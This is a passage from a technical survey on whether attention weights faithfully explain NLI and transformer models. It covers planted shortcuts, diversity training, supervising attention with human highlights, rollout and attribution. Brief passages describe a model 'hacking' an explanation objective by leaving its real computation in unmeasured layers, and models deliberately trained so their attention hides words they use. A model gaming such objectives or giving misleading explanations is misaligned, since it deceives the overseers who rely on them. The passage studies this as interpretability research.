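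Scoring maps only on hard pairs that the model labels correctly would be an improvement, since the usual cues fail there, but it wouldn't completely solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all the contradictions that contain "no" would leave "no" mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a cue for those labels.

### Planting a shortcut

A surer approach is to plant a shortcut in the training data, so that the right explanation is known in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial words into some of the training texts and let those words determine the label. They then checked that the trained model was nearly perfect on new texts containing the words, and that a model trained on the original data did no better than chance on the same texts. If both hold, the first model must be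 using the planted words, and a faithful explanation should rank them at the top.

Bastings and colleagues tested explanation methods on LSTMs and transformers that classified reviews by sentiment and comments by toxicity. Some of the shortcuts in their tests needed two words together, or two words in a particular order. They found that some of the most popular versions of gradient methods and LIME did badly even on simple shortcuts, and that details such as how to turn a gradient vector into one number could decide the result. They left attention out, citing earlier evidence against it.

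*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* reports the best test with planted clues of attention in a recurrent model. It randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM with a single row of attention labelled over 97% of test reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

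A variant of the experiment put the informative articles in one half of each review and uninformative ones in the other. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, and the uninformative articles received about as much. When the informative articles were in the first half, one run put almost all its attention on them, but other runs did not.

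These results count strongly against interpreting the weights as scores for words. They count less clearly against interpreting them as a description of the hidden states, because a BiLSTM can carry the information that an article was "the" into the state at "beer". A high weight on that state may accurately show where the classifier got its evidence.

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) describes a test that planted words in MultiNLI hypotheses. In one version, every entailed hypothesis began with "Indeed," and every other hypothesis with "Though,". A large transformer trained on these data was over 97% accurate. Masking hypothesis words one at a time gave the right result in 98% of 1,000 cases, identifying the planted word when it should and another word when it should not. The figure was 97% when the planted words singled out contradiction and 96% when they singled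 out neutral. So a method that changes the input can find a hypothesis-only cue, but the study did not test attention.

Heat maps of single words have trouble showing other shortcuts. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, studied models that predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Such a model would predict that "The banker is in a tall building" entails "the banker is tall". A faithful map would have to highlight every word, which would not help a reader identify the shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead retrieved the training examples that most influenced the prediction and highlighted words in those. An alignment grid would link "banker" with "banker" and "tall" with "tall", but it could do so whether or not the model had detected the difference in meaning. Sentence length is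 another cue, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer than entailed ones, but no highlighted word can represent it.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) found that shortcuts in text classification can change the attention patterns of particular heads, the separate sets of weights within a transformer layer. To score words from these patterns, the study had to identify the relevant heads, then combine each weight with the content that the head moves.

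None of these studies planted a shortcut in NLI data and checked whether a recurrent model's attention revealed it. The outcome is partly predictable for some designs. A single row of attention weights over the premise cannot highlight a cue in the hypothesis, and in ESIM such a cue can affect the prediction without passing through the alignment weights.

Gate plots are more likely to reveal a planted word, because they cover every word of both sentences. If gate saliency works as Ghaeini and colleagues believed, it should peak at a planted word in the hypothesis. The word would have to appear at random positions, to rule out the LSTM's bias towards late words as the cause of the peak.

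## Can training make attention a better explanation?

Except where Thorne and colleagues added penalties, the experiments so far used models trained only to predict labels. This training does not reward interpretable attention weights, so several groups changed it. Some started from the theory that the weights in recurrent models seem to matter so little because the hidden states of a sentence resemble one another, and averaging similar vectors gives nearly the same result whatever the weights are.

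### When hidden states look alike

The table shows the effect for a two-word sentence in which each word has a hidden state of two numbers. It gives the weighted average of the hidden states before and after the words swap attention weights.

| Hidden states | Average with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Average with weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Distance between the averages | Conicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | (1, 0.08) | (1, −0.08) | 0.16 | 0.995 |
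| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.13 | 0.71 |

The heat map changes by the same amount in both rows, but the average changes seven times as much in the second. If the classifier receives only the average, swapping the weights in the first row might not change the label.

The last column is the measure that Mohankumar and colleagues used for how alike the states are. Conicity is the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states:

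conicity = (1/m) Σ_i cos(h_i, h̄), where h̄ = (1/m) Σ_i h_i

Conicity equals 1 when all *m* states point in the same direction. It stays above 0 even when the states are at right angles to one another, because each state is part of the mean it is compared with. For *m* such states of equal length, conicity is 1/√m, which is 0.71 for two words and 0.27 for fourteen, the average length of an SNLI premise. Mohankumar and colleagues got the same 0.27 for SNLI when they replaced the hidden states with vectors pointing in random directions.

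The hidden states of their ordinary LSTM had a conicity of 0.56 on SNLI. They described such states as lying in a "narrow cone", which seems too strong for this dataset. If the states have equal lengths, the average cosine between two different states is

(conicity² − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

For a premise of 14 words and a conicity of 0.56, this gives 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. The same calculation gives 0.47 for film reviews, where conicity was 0.69, so the theory suits film reviews better than NLI.

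Conicity also doesn't take the classifier into account. Suppose the classifier multiplies the second number by 50 and the first by 0. In the first row of the table, swapping the attention weights then changes the score from 4 to −4, which would reverse a two-way decision even though the states are almost parallel. A large component that all the states share raises conicity, but it doesn't make the score less sensitive to the attention weights if the classifier doesn't use it.

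*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) examines a more relevant quantity, the classifier's prediction from each hidden state alone. In one film-review sentence, an ordinary model gave nearly the same prediction from most of the words as from the whole sentence, so attention could move almost anywhere without changing the answer. A penalty during training kept the hidden states of neutral words close to the boundary between positive and negative. Only a few words could then produce a confident prediction, and the output became much more sensitive to the attention weights.

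### Training the states to differ

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making the hidden states less alike. Their orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state its component along the average of the earlier states. Their diversity LSTM keeps the standard equations but adds a term to the training loss, equal to the conicity of the first text's states (the premise, in SNLI) times a constant. The constant was 0.1 for SNLI and 0.5 for most other datasets.

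| Model on SNLI | Accuracy | Conicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 78.2% | 0.56 |
| Diversity LSTM | 77.0% | 0.12 |
| Orthogonal LSTM | 76.5% | 0.27 |
| No recurrence | 75.4% | not reported |

The diversity LSTM's loss of 1.3 points is over two fifths of the benefit of having an LSTM, since removing the recurrence altogether loses only 2.9 points. Its conicity is also well below the 0.27 of unrelated vectors, so its states point slightly away from one another on average and partly cancel when added.

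On several datasets, the label changed after fewer erasures in the new models than in the ordinary LSTM, and shuffling the attention weights changed the output more. Mohankumar and colleagues concluded that the weights had become more faithful. They discussed these two tests across tasks and did not single out SNLI. The results would mean less on SNLI because their classifier, like Jain and Wallace's, receives the hypothesis only through the attention weights, so the weights must affect the label even without diversity training.

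The comparison with gradients is more informative. Diversity training raised the average Pearson correlation between attention and gradients on every dataset except SNLI, in some cases by a lot (from 0.19 to 0.58 for paraphrases of questions). On SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51, and the correlation with integrated gradients fell from 0.38 to 0.26. Mohankumar and colleagues did not comment on this exception. The same comparison also measured the divergence between the two sets of weights, which improved slightly on SNLI, so the evidence that agreement got worse there is mixed.

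People nevertheless preferred the new maps. For 200 SNLI pairs, three annotators each saw the sentences, the predictions and both models' heat maps, and chose the map that better explained the prediction. The majority preferred the diversity LSTM in 62.2% of cases. The preference was much stronger for paraphrases (88.4%) and for simple questions about a short story (99.0%). So on SNLI the maps became more plausible while their agreement with gradients got worse. Earlier sections showed that gradients are an unreliable standard, but this result still suggests that plausibility and faithfulness need not improve together.

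The exception may occur because the weights in this model also have to carry information about the hypothesis to the classifier. When the states point in very different directions, moving a little weight from one to another changes the average a lot, which makes it easier to encode a label in the weights alone. The training objective doesn't prevent this, because it requires the states to differ but doesn't require the state at "playing" to represent that word.

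Mohankumar and colleagues checked whether attention fell on informative words in tasks with a single text. They trained another model to find a small set of words sufficient for the prediction, then measured the attention on those words. In sentences from film reviews, the share of attention on the selected words rose from 35% to 62%, even though these words made up less of the text. They did not run this test on SNLI.

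*Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) took nearly the opposite approach. At each training step, Kitada and Iyatomi looked for the small change to the attention scores that would alter the model's prediction most, then trained the model to keep its prediction despite that change. The method needs no labels, so they could use half of the SNLI training pairs as unlabelled data.

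The correlation between attention and gradients on SNLI rose from 0.741 to 0.808, and accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%. Part of the gain came from the additional data, since an earlier version that used only the labelled half reached a correlation of 0.772 and an accuracy of 77.2%. On MultiNLI, the correlation rose from 0.517 to 0.647.

Mohankumar and colleagues treated greater sensitivity to the attention weights as a sign of faithfulness, while Kitada and Iyatomi trained models to be less sensitive to them and called the result more interpretable. These aims are compatible in principle, because a model's output can stay stable under small changes to its attention scores and still change when the scores are completely shuffled. But both groups counted a higher correlation between attention and gradients as a success, so that correlation evidently doesn't identify which kind of model has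 more faithful attention.

### Sparser maps, a rule of thumb, or human marks

A more direct approach is to specify what the map should look like. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared three ways of doing this on e-SNLI and two datasets of single texts. Their NLI model has a BiLSTM and one row of attention weights for each sentence, computed from a summary of the other sentence. Only the two weighted averages reach the classifier. They trained it with the loss

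L = L_label + λ L_attention

where λ was between 0 and 0.1, and the attention term took one of three forms:

- **Sparsity.** The term is the entropy of the weights, so the model gains by concentrating its attention on few words.
- **A heuristic.** The term penalises the distance from the similarity rule in Nguyen and colleagues' earlier study, which favours nouns, verbs and adjectives that resemble words in the other sentence.
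- **Human marks.** The term rewards overlap with the words that the e-SNLI annotators highlighted.

All three made the maps on e-SNLI more similar to the human highlights, but their side effects differed. Sparsity was hard to tune. In one pair, the premise describes two children lying on a rug with some wooden bricks, and the hypothesis describes two children on a rug. At λ = 0.06, the attention had collapsed onto one word in each sentence, "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis, so the maps were sparse but highlighted the wrong words. At that setting, the model's F1 score for the labels had also dropped from 0.815 to about 0.793.

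Training on the human marks also made predictions worse on e-SNLI, but not on the other two datasets. Nguyen and colleagues blamed the annotation instructions, which told people to skip words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise. This explanation fits the model's design, because moving attention away from repeated words such as "kid" and "garden" gives the classifier less of the information it needs to match the two sentences. The heuristic avoids this problem by giving repeated nouns high scores, and it improved the maps on e-SNLI without hurting the predictions.

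Training the attention weights directly on the human marks did not work, so Nguyen and colleagues passed the raw scores through the function σ and trained the results instead. The model still used the softmax weights to make its predictions. All the σ values can change while the softmax weights stay the same, as happens when the same amount is added to every score.

The number of LSTM layers mattered more than the choice of method. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiments with one, three and five BiLSTM layers below the attention. The deeper models classified better, but their attention matched the human highlights less well, whichever constraint they used. Each layer mixes more context into the state at a word, so a weight on "garden" is less informative about the word itself. Mohankumar and colleagues' theory would predict this result, though Nguyen and colleagues did not measure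 conicity. They took the result as a reason to doubt that attention in deep transformers could be plausible, and reported that early trials with models like BERT had given little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible weights.

### Training a transformer on the human highlights

A transformer's attention can match the highlights rather well if it is trained to. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT this way in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. BERT is a transformer with twelve layers of twelve heads each. Its classifier uses the final state of a special token in front of the two sentences, and each head computes its own weights from this token to all the others. Stacey and colleagues trained these weights in the last layer.

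Stacey and colleagues took their targets from both kinds of explanation in e-SNLI, the highlighted words and the written sentences. In one pair, a wet brown dog swims towards the camera in the premise and a dog is sleeping in his bed in the hypothesis. An annotator wrote, "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." Ignoring stop words, the explanation shares "dog" and "swims" with the premise and "dog" and "sleeping" with the hypothesis, so each of these four words gets a target weight of 0.25 and the rest get 0. The best results came from averaging these targets with similar ones based on the highlights. For neutral pairs with no highlights in the premise, they used the written explanation alone, so that the model would still attend to both sentences.

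The training loss was

L = L_label + (λ/H) Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

where a_hi is the weight that head *h* gives to token *i*, d_i is the target, and *H* is the number of heads trained in this way. Training only the three heads that benefited most worked better than training all twelve, presumably because it left the others free to do something else.

The table shows accuracy averaged over 25 training runs, with all models trained only on SNLI. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. HANS contains pairs for which simple rules, such as "shared words mean entailment", give the wrong answer. People wrote the ANLI pairs to fool models.

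| Test set | BERT | BERT with trained attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36% | 80.15% | +0.79 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as its training data | 72.28% | 73.19% | +0.91 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 72.52% | 73.36% | +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81% | 31.41% | −0.40 |

The gains are small, but all the differences were statistically significant except the drop on ANLI. As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT, to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard, so the benefit depended on which words the training favoured, not on restricting attention in general. With DeBERTa, a stronger transformer, the gain on SNLI shrank to 0.1 points (from 92.59% to 92.69%).

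The maps changed far more than the predictions. Stacey and colleagues selected words whose weights passed a cut-off and compared them with the human highlights, as Thorne and colleagues had done.

| Method | F1 on the premise | F1 on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0 | 49.8 |
| BERT with trained attention | 56.9 | 69.1 |
| LIME on Thorne and colleagues' LSTM | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| Thorne and colleagues' tagger | 55.7 | 65.4 |

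Ordinary BERT selected almost nothing in the premise, and on the hypothesis it did slightly worse than selecting every word (about 52). It often gave the most weight to a full stop. The trained model beat even the tagger, which was designed to predict the highlights. But it may have developed the same fault as the tagger, since the words it most often weighted highest after training included "man", "woman" and "people".

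Stacey and colleagues got a close match in a much deeper network than those of Nguyen and colleagues, whose attention barely matched with five layers. The most likely reason is that the two kinds of attention have different roles. In the BiLSTM model, everything the classifier receives passes through the trained weights, whereas in BERT the trained weights belong to only three of the 144 heads, and each token's state also passes directly from layer to layer. Training an attention map to match is much easier when the rest of the network can work as before.

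### Do plausible maps become faithful?

For the same reason, the close match is weak evidence of faithfulness. The model can satisfy the training objective either by starting to base its predictions on the words people highlight, or by keeping its old computation and adjusting only the attention weights that the training loss measures. We can't tell from accuracy which of these happened. On SNLI-hard, the trained BERT made about 4% fewer errors, while its attention to the premise went from matching no highlights to matching many of them.

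Stacey and colleagues had some evidence that training changed more than the attention it targeted. In ordinary BERT, the second-to-last layer gave 31% of its attention to the premise and the separator after it. That share rose to 55% when three heads in the last layer were trained, although the loss didn't include the lower layer's attention. Combined with the larger gains on SNLI-hard than on SNLI as a whole, this suggests that the model came to use the premise more. It doesn't show that the model used the particular words highlighted on the map. A direct test would be to delete those words from the input of both models and check whether the trained one loses more confidence, but Stacey and colleagues reported no such test.

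Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, investigated this problem in sentiment classification rather than NLI. They argued that earlier studies, including the one by Stacey and colleagues, had compared human highlights only with the maps they had trained. If a model really relies more on the highlighted words, other methods of measuring word importance should show it too.

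They trained a transformer on sentences from film reviews and made one of three kinds of map match the human marks: the attention in the top layer, attention rollout (which combines the attention of all the layers), or input × gradient. Then they measured how well every kind of map matched the marks, including DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network. In the table, 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking. "Joint" training adds the two losses, as Stacey and colleagues did, while "strict" training forces the match with the human marks to be close to the best achievable.

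| What the training targeted | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1 for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Top-layer attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 91.1 |
| Input × gradient, strict | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 |

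Training the top-layer attention improved the top-layer attention map but had little effect on anything else. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the model was "hacking" the objective by leaving the implausible part of its computation in the lower layers, which the loss did not measure.

Only strict training on a map that covers the whole network changed the other measures. This training seems to have changed what the model actually relied on, but it also lowered the F1 score by about three points. On longer film reviews from another source, strict training on input × gradient lowered the score from 91.0 to 75.8. Forcing the model to use the words people mark evidently kept it from using other words it needed.

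These results also weaken the argument from accuracy on new kinds of data. Joint training on top-layer attention raised the score on the longer film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, but the other measures gave little sign that the model relied more on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues thought the benefit came mostly from fewer bad training runs. The gains on MultiNLI and HANS could have a similar cause, although the shuffled control shows that the choice of words mattered in NLI.

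Ferreira and colleagues expected other tasks to behave like sentiment analysis but did not test any. NLI could be different, because a model might improve by learning to use the premise more. Still, their result puts the burden of proof on anyone who trains an attention map to look right and then offers it as an explanation. Researchers have even deliberately trained models whose attention hides words that the models use.

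Later work with marked words has not settled the question for NLI. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the last-layer attention of four small transformers on words marked by people, for six kinds of task. The effects depended heavily on the task and the model. BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics rose by 14%, but on e-SNLI the training had almost no effect on BERT or Pythia, and it lowered ModernBERT's score by 2% and GPT-Neo's by 1%.

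This doesn't contradict the gain that Stacey and colleagues found. Three training runs per model are too few to detect an increase of 0.4 points on a score near 90. The effect in the earlier study was real but tiny, and it may not carry over to every architecture.

Kamp and colleagues also tested faithfulness by comparing the probability the model gave the correct label on the full text and on the marked words alone, much as DeYoung and colleagues had done with top-ranked words. If a model had learned to rely on the marked words, the difference should be closer to zero. Training did not bring the difference closer to zero for BERT and Pythia, averaged over the tasks. The test is imperfect, since a handful of words without their sentence is unlike anything in the training data, and an average over tasks could conceal an improvement on e-SNLI. But the result agrees with what Ferreira and colleagues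 found by other means.

One alternative is to put a test of faithfulness in the training loss. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 method called IvRA, which trains transformer attention on criteria such as whether the highlighted words are enough to produce the prediction. Faithfulness is the right property to train for, but a model trained to pass one test may do so without becoming more faithful in other respects, so the evaluation would need a different test.

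### Models that select before they predict

Ordinary attention weights are never exactly zero, so even a word with a pale cell in the heat map contributes something. Other models avoid this by having one part select words from the input and another part, the predictor, receive only those words. If the predictor never receives "garden", the content of "garden" can't have influenced it directly, which is a stronger guarantee than any heat map offers. Nguyen and colleagues, who left such models out of their comparison, wrote that they have advantages in faithfulness but lose accuracy when the selection is small, because the predictor loses the context.

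*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) applies the idea to pairs of words in SNLI. It replaces the softmax in Parikh and colleagues' decomposable attention model with a distribution that can produce exact zeros. Each cell of the alignment grid is drawn separately, and a penalty controls how many are non-zero. With a target of 10%, the trained model used 8.5% of the cells, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.5% to 85.5%. In the garden example, using 8.5% of the cells would leave about five of the 63 possible links between the premise and the napping hypothesis.

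Unlike a softmax grid, the new grid can leave a word such as "family" unlinked. A missing link is informative because a hypothesis word with no counterpart in the premise is often the reason for a neutral label.

However, a zero link guarantees only that the model did not blend that pair of words. The model may still have used each word separately. In Parikh and colleagues' design, the comparison step takes in every word along with its counterpart. If all the links to "nap" are zero, the counterpart is empty, but "nap" itself still reaches the classifier. A model could therefore predict contradiction from "nap" alone while the grid showed a few sensible links between other words.

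Models that hide whole words from the predictor block that route, but the selector, the part that chooses the words, usually processes the full text. It can therefore predict the label and encode it in its selection, just as a single row of attention weights can. The explanation would then correctly show which words the predictor received but would not help readers understand why the model predicted that label. Training the selector on words that people have marked makes this less likely, but it also dictates what the explanation should be.

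*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) describes a language model that takes training for explanation much further without relying on attention weights. The paper sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation must predict the effect of an intervention on the model, and the intervention must be of a kind that occurred in training. Deleting a word from the input of an ordinary classifier often violates the second condition, which is why erasure tests are hard to interpret.

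Their model, Steerling-8B, was trained to reconstruct text in which random words were masked, so a masked word is a normal input for it. To measure how much a word mattered to an output, they mask it and record the change, as in leave-one-out. The model also routes part of its computation through about 33,000 labelled concepts. The contributions of these concepts, plus an unexplained remainder, add up exactly to each output. On standard benchmarks, the model came within roughly 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

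Madsen and colleagues did not study NLI, but their conditions suggest a better way to train an NLI model's attention. The training data would include pairs with some words masked, so that masking "nap" or "playing" became a fair test of each word's importance. An added loss would compare each word's attention weight with the measured effect of masking that word, rather than with an annotator's highlights. The resulting maps might well look worse to people, especially where the model had relied on a hypothesis-only cue.

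## Does attention explain the decisions of transformers and large language models?

ESIM computes one grid of alignment scores, so it is clear which grid to draw, but a transformer has no single grid of this kind. BERT, for example, reads the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, with a start token in front and a separator after each sentence. Leaving aside full stops, the garden premise and the napping hypothesis fill 19 positions. Each of BERT's 144 attention heads computes a weight from every position to every position, which makes 361 weights per head and 51,984 for a single decision.

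Only 126 of a head's 361 weights connect a word in one sentence with a word in the other. The rest connect words in the same sentence or involve the special tokens. Each row sums to one over the whole sequence, so the weight for a word with no counterpart, such as "family" in the neutral hypothesis, can go to its own sentence or to a separator. In ESIM, that weight had to go to words in the premise.

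A head computes its output for position *i* in two steps:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

Here x_j is the state at position *j*. The query q_i and the key k_j are vectors that the head computes from the states at *i* and *j*, and *d* is their length, 64 in BERT. The function f multiplies x_j by two more learned matrices, which gives the vector that position *j* contributes. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the state at position *i* (the residual connection), then applies a small feedforward network to each position separately. After the last layer, the classifier receives only the start token's state.

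In the first layer, an attention weight on "nap" applies to a vector that represents "nap" and its position. By the second layer, the state at "nap" also contains information from other words, and each later layer mixes the states again. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) plotted the attention weights of a six-layer transformer and found them almost uniform above the third layer.

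Most large language models are decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the premise comes first, "nap" in the hypothesis can attend to "playing" in the premise but not vice versa, so half of ESIM's map has no equivalent.

### Turning many grids into one map

The easiest way to get a single map is to average the weights over heads, and often over layers too. This ignores the mixing. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to take it into account. Rollout treats each layer as half attention and half unchanged state, to allow for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

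A = ½W + ½I, rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

W is a layer's attention grid, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix.

For example, a model might have two layers and three positions: the start token, "playing" and "nap". In layer 1, "nap" puts 0.8 of its weight on "playing" and 0.2 on itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the start token puts 0.8 on "nap" and 0.1 each on "playing" and itself. After halving, 0.40 of the start token's content comes from the state at "nap". Since 0.4 of that state came from "playing", "playing" contributes 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 through "nap" and 0.05 directly.

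| Importance for the start token | Start token | "playing" | "nap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Attention flow | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

For the same run of the same model, the raw weights make "nap" eight times as important as "playing", rollout makes them nearly equal, and attention flow puts "playing" ahead. Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's other method, is in the last row. It treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, so a route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. The route from "playing" through "nap" carries 0.40, and the direct route adds 0.05.

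To compare the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained their six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the prediction. The table shows the average rank correlation between that effect and the start token's attention.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
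| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, where most people would look, rollout is far better than raw attention, but the raw weights of the first layer do about as well as rollout through all six layers. The advantage also nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a pretrained model, on a sentiment task, where the last layer's correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

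Rollout uses only attention weights. It fixes the residual connection's share at one half, however large the states are, and leaves out the feedforward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states change. The map also doesn't depend on the label, so the napping pair would get the same map whether we wanted to explain why BERT predicted contradiction or why it didn't predict neutral.

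Abnar and Zuidema themselves pointed out that rollout has a further problem in decoders, where it favours the beginning of the text because later positions can't receive attention from earlier ones. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on decoders. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which perturbs the attention and measures the effect on the output.

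### Large weights on empty positions

A position's contribution also depends on the vector f(x_j) that its attention weight α_ij multiplies. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the product, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖. In one of BERT's heads, the length of f(x_j) ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a weight of 0.8 on the shortest vector would contribute less (0.77) than a weight of 0.1 on the longest (1.27).

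This matters most for the special tokens. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives large attention weights to separators, full stops and commas. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that these positions contributed little, because their vectors were short where their weights were large. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

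The likely reason is the softmax, which forces a head's weights to sum to one. When the head's output isn't needed, it still has to put its weight somewhere, so it puts it on a position whose vector is close to zero. These positions are called attention sinks, and in decoders the first token is usually one of them. On a heat map, a sink is the brightest cell in its row, so it looks important even though it contributes almost nothing to the output. This probably also explains why ordinary BERT often gave most weight to a full stop in the experiments of Stacey and colleagues.

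BERT discounts common words in a similar way. Averaged over heads, rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), while the weights showed no relation to rarity (0.06). Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted more accurate word alignments from a German-to-English translation model when they weighted by length than when they used the raw weights. That is encouraging for mapping premise words to hypothesis words. But a long vector can point in a direction that later layers do not use, and its length does not indicate whether it favours contradiction or counts against it.

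*Self-Attention Attribution* brings in the label by applying integrated gradients, described earlier, to the attention weights, starting from zero. For head *h* of a layer with attention weights A, the score is

A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(*t*A)/∂A_h d*t*

where F is the model's output for the label. In practice, averaging the derivative over 20 steps is enough. Because the derivative passes through everything above the layer, this score includes the vectors, the later layers and the label. It still says nothing about what the states already contained when they reached the layer, so a high score for "nap" in layer 10 belongs to a position more than to a word. And halfway along the path the weights sum to one half, which never happens in a working transformer.

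### BERT on NLI

*Self-Attention Attribution* applies this score to BERT on MultiNLI. In an example where BERT predicts contradiction, one head has large attention weights between the separator and the other tokens, but these get little attribution. Most of it goes to connections between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second. In an entailment example, the strongest links in the lower layers are within each sentence. In higher layers, information flows from "add something extra" in one sentence to "supplement" in the other.

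These examples are the same kind of evidence as the ones Ghaeini and colleagues chose for ESIM, and just as persuasive. The paper's experiments on removing attention heads are stronger evidence. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution from every layer cut accuracy drastically, while removing heads chosen by their average attention weights reduced it less. With only a tenth of its heads left, BERT labelled about 60% of MultiNLI pairs correctly if the heads were chosen by attribution, and about 40% if they were chosen by a rival gradient method. The important heads were roughly the same for MultiNLI, another entailment dataset and a paraphrase dataset, but different for sentiment.

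That supports using the scores to rank heads. For word pairs, the best evidence is an adversarial attack in which the researchers inserted the word patterns with the highest attribution into other inputs. Adding one such pattern to the premise lowered BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs from 82.87% to 0.8%. So the method had found words that strongly affect BERT's predictions wherever they occur. The result also means that BERT relied on a shortcut in the premise, besides the familiar ones in the hypothesis. The attack doesn't establish that the scores are right for sentence pairs without such a pattern.

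Vashishth and colleagues, who had reduced a recurrent model to guessing on SNLI by making its attention weights uniform, also shuffled the attention weights of fine-tuned BERT in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially, this time on single texts as well as sentence pairs. They attributed the drop on single texts to self-attention, which their proof about gates does not cover.

The damage from scrambling attention weights in several layers has a simpler explanation, much like the one for the recurrent model. Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between positions, and the classifier receives only the start token's state. Without attention, that state would contain nothing from either sentence. Scrambling the weights is therefore bound to do damage, whether or not large weights matter more than small ones.

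*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), the largest early comparison of explanation methods on e-SNLI, did not include attention. It tested LIME, two other methods that perturb the input, and several gradient methods on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. It scored each method on five properties, including agreement with human highlights, faithfulness (how much performance falls as more of the top-ranked words are masked) and consistency between models trained from different random seeds.

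Gradient methods did best overall, but, as in the tests with planted shortcuts, their results depended heavily on how they turned each word's gradient vector into one number. For BERT on e-SNLI, input × gradient averaged 0.796 with the length of the vector and 0.364 with the mean of its entries. LIME averaged 0.809, and random scores averaged 0.201. Attention maps have this problem to a greater degree, since there are even more ways to reduce 51,984 weights to 16 word scores. Atanasova and colleagues also found that models with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily agree closely with people.

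Basu and Chakraborty later included attention in a smaller test of BERT on e-SNLI. They kept only the words that each method ranked highest and measured how much of the prediction remained. The words chosen by LIME preserved 45% of it, those chosen by integrated gradients 41%, by the gradient 38% and by attention 35%. None of the four methods showed a statistically significant advantage over random words on any pair.

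### Can theory settle it?

Two recent papers try to resolve the dispute mathematically, and they reach opposite conclusions. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a transformer small enough to work out by hand, with one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. With a single head, its output is

f = Σ_t α_t s_t

where α_t is the start token's weight on word *t*, and s_t is the score that the classifier gives to that word's value vector. They proved that for long texts, LIME's coefficient for a word that occurs once is approximately

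(3/2) × (α_t s_t − α′_t s′_t)

where α′_t and s′_t are the weight and score of the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place.

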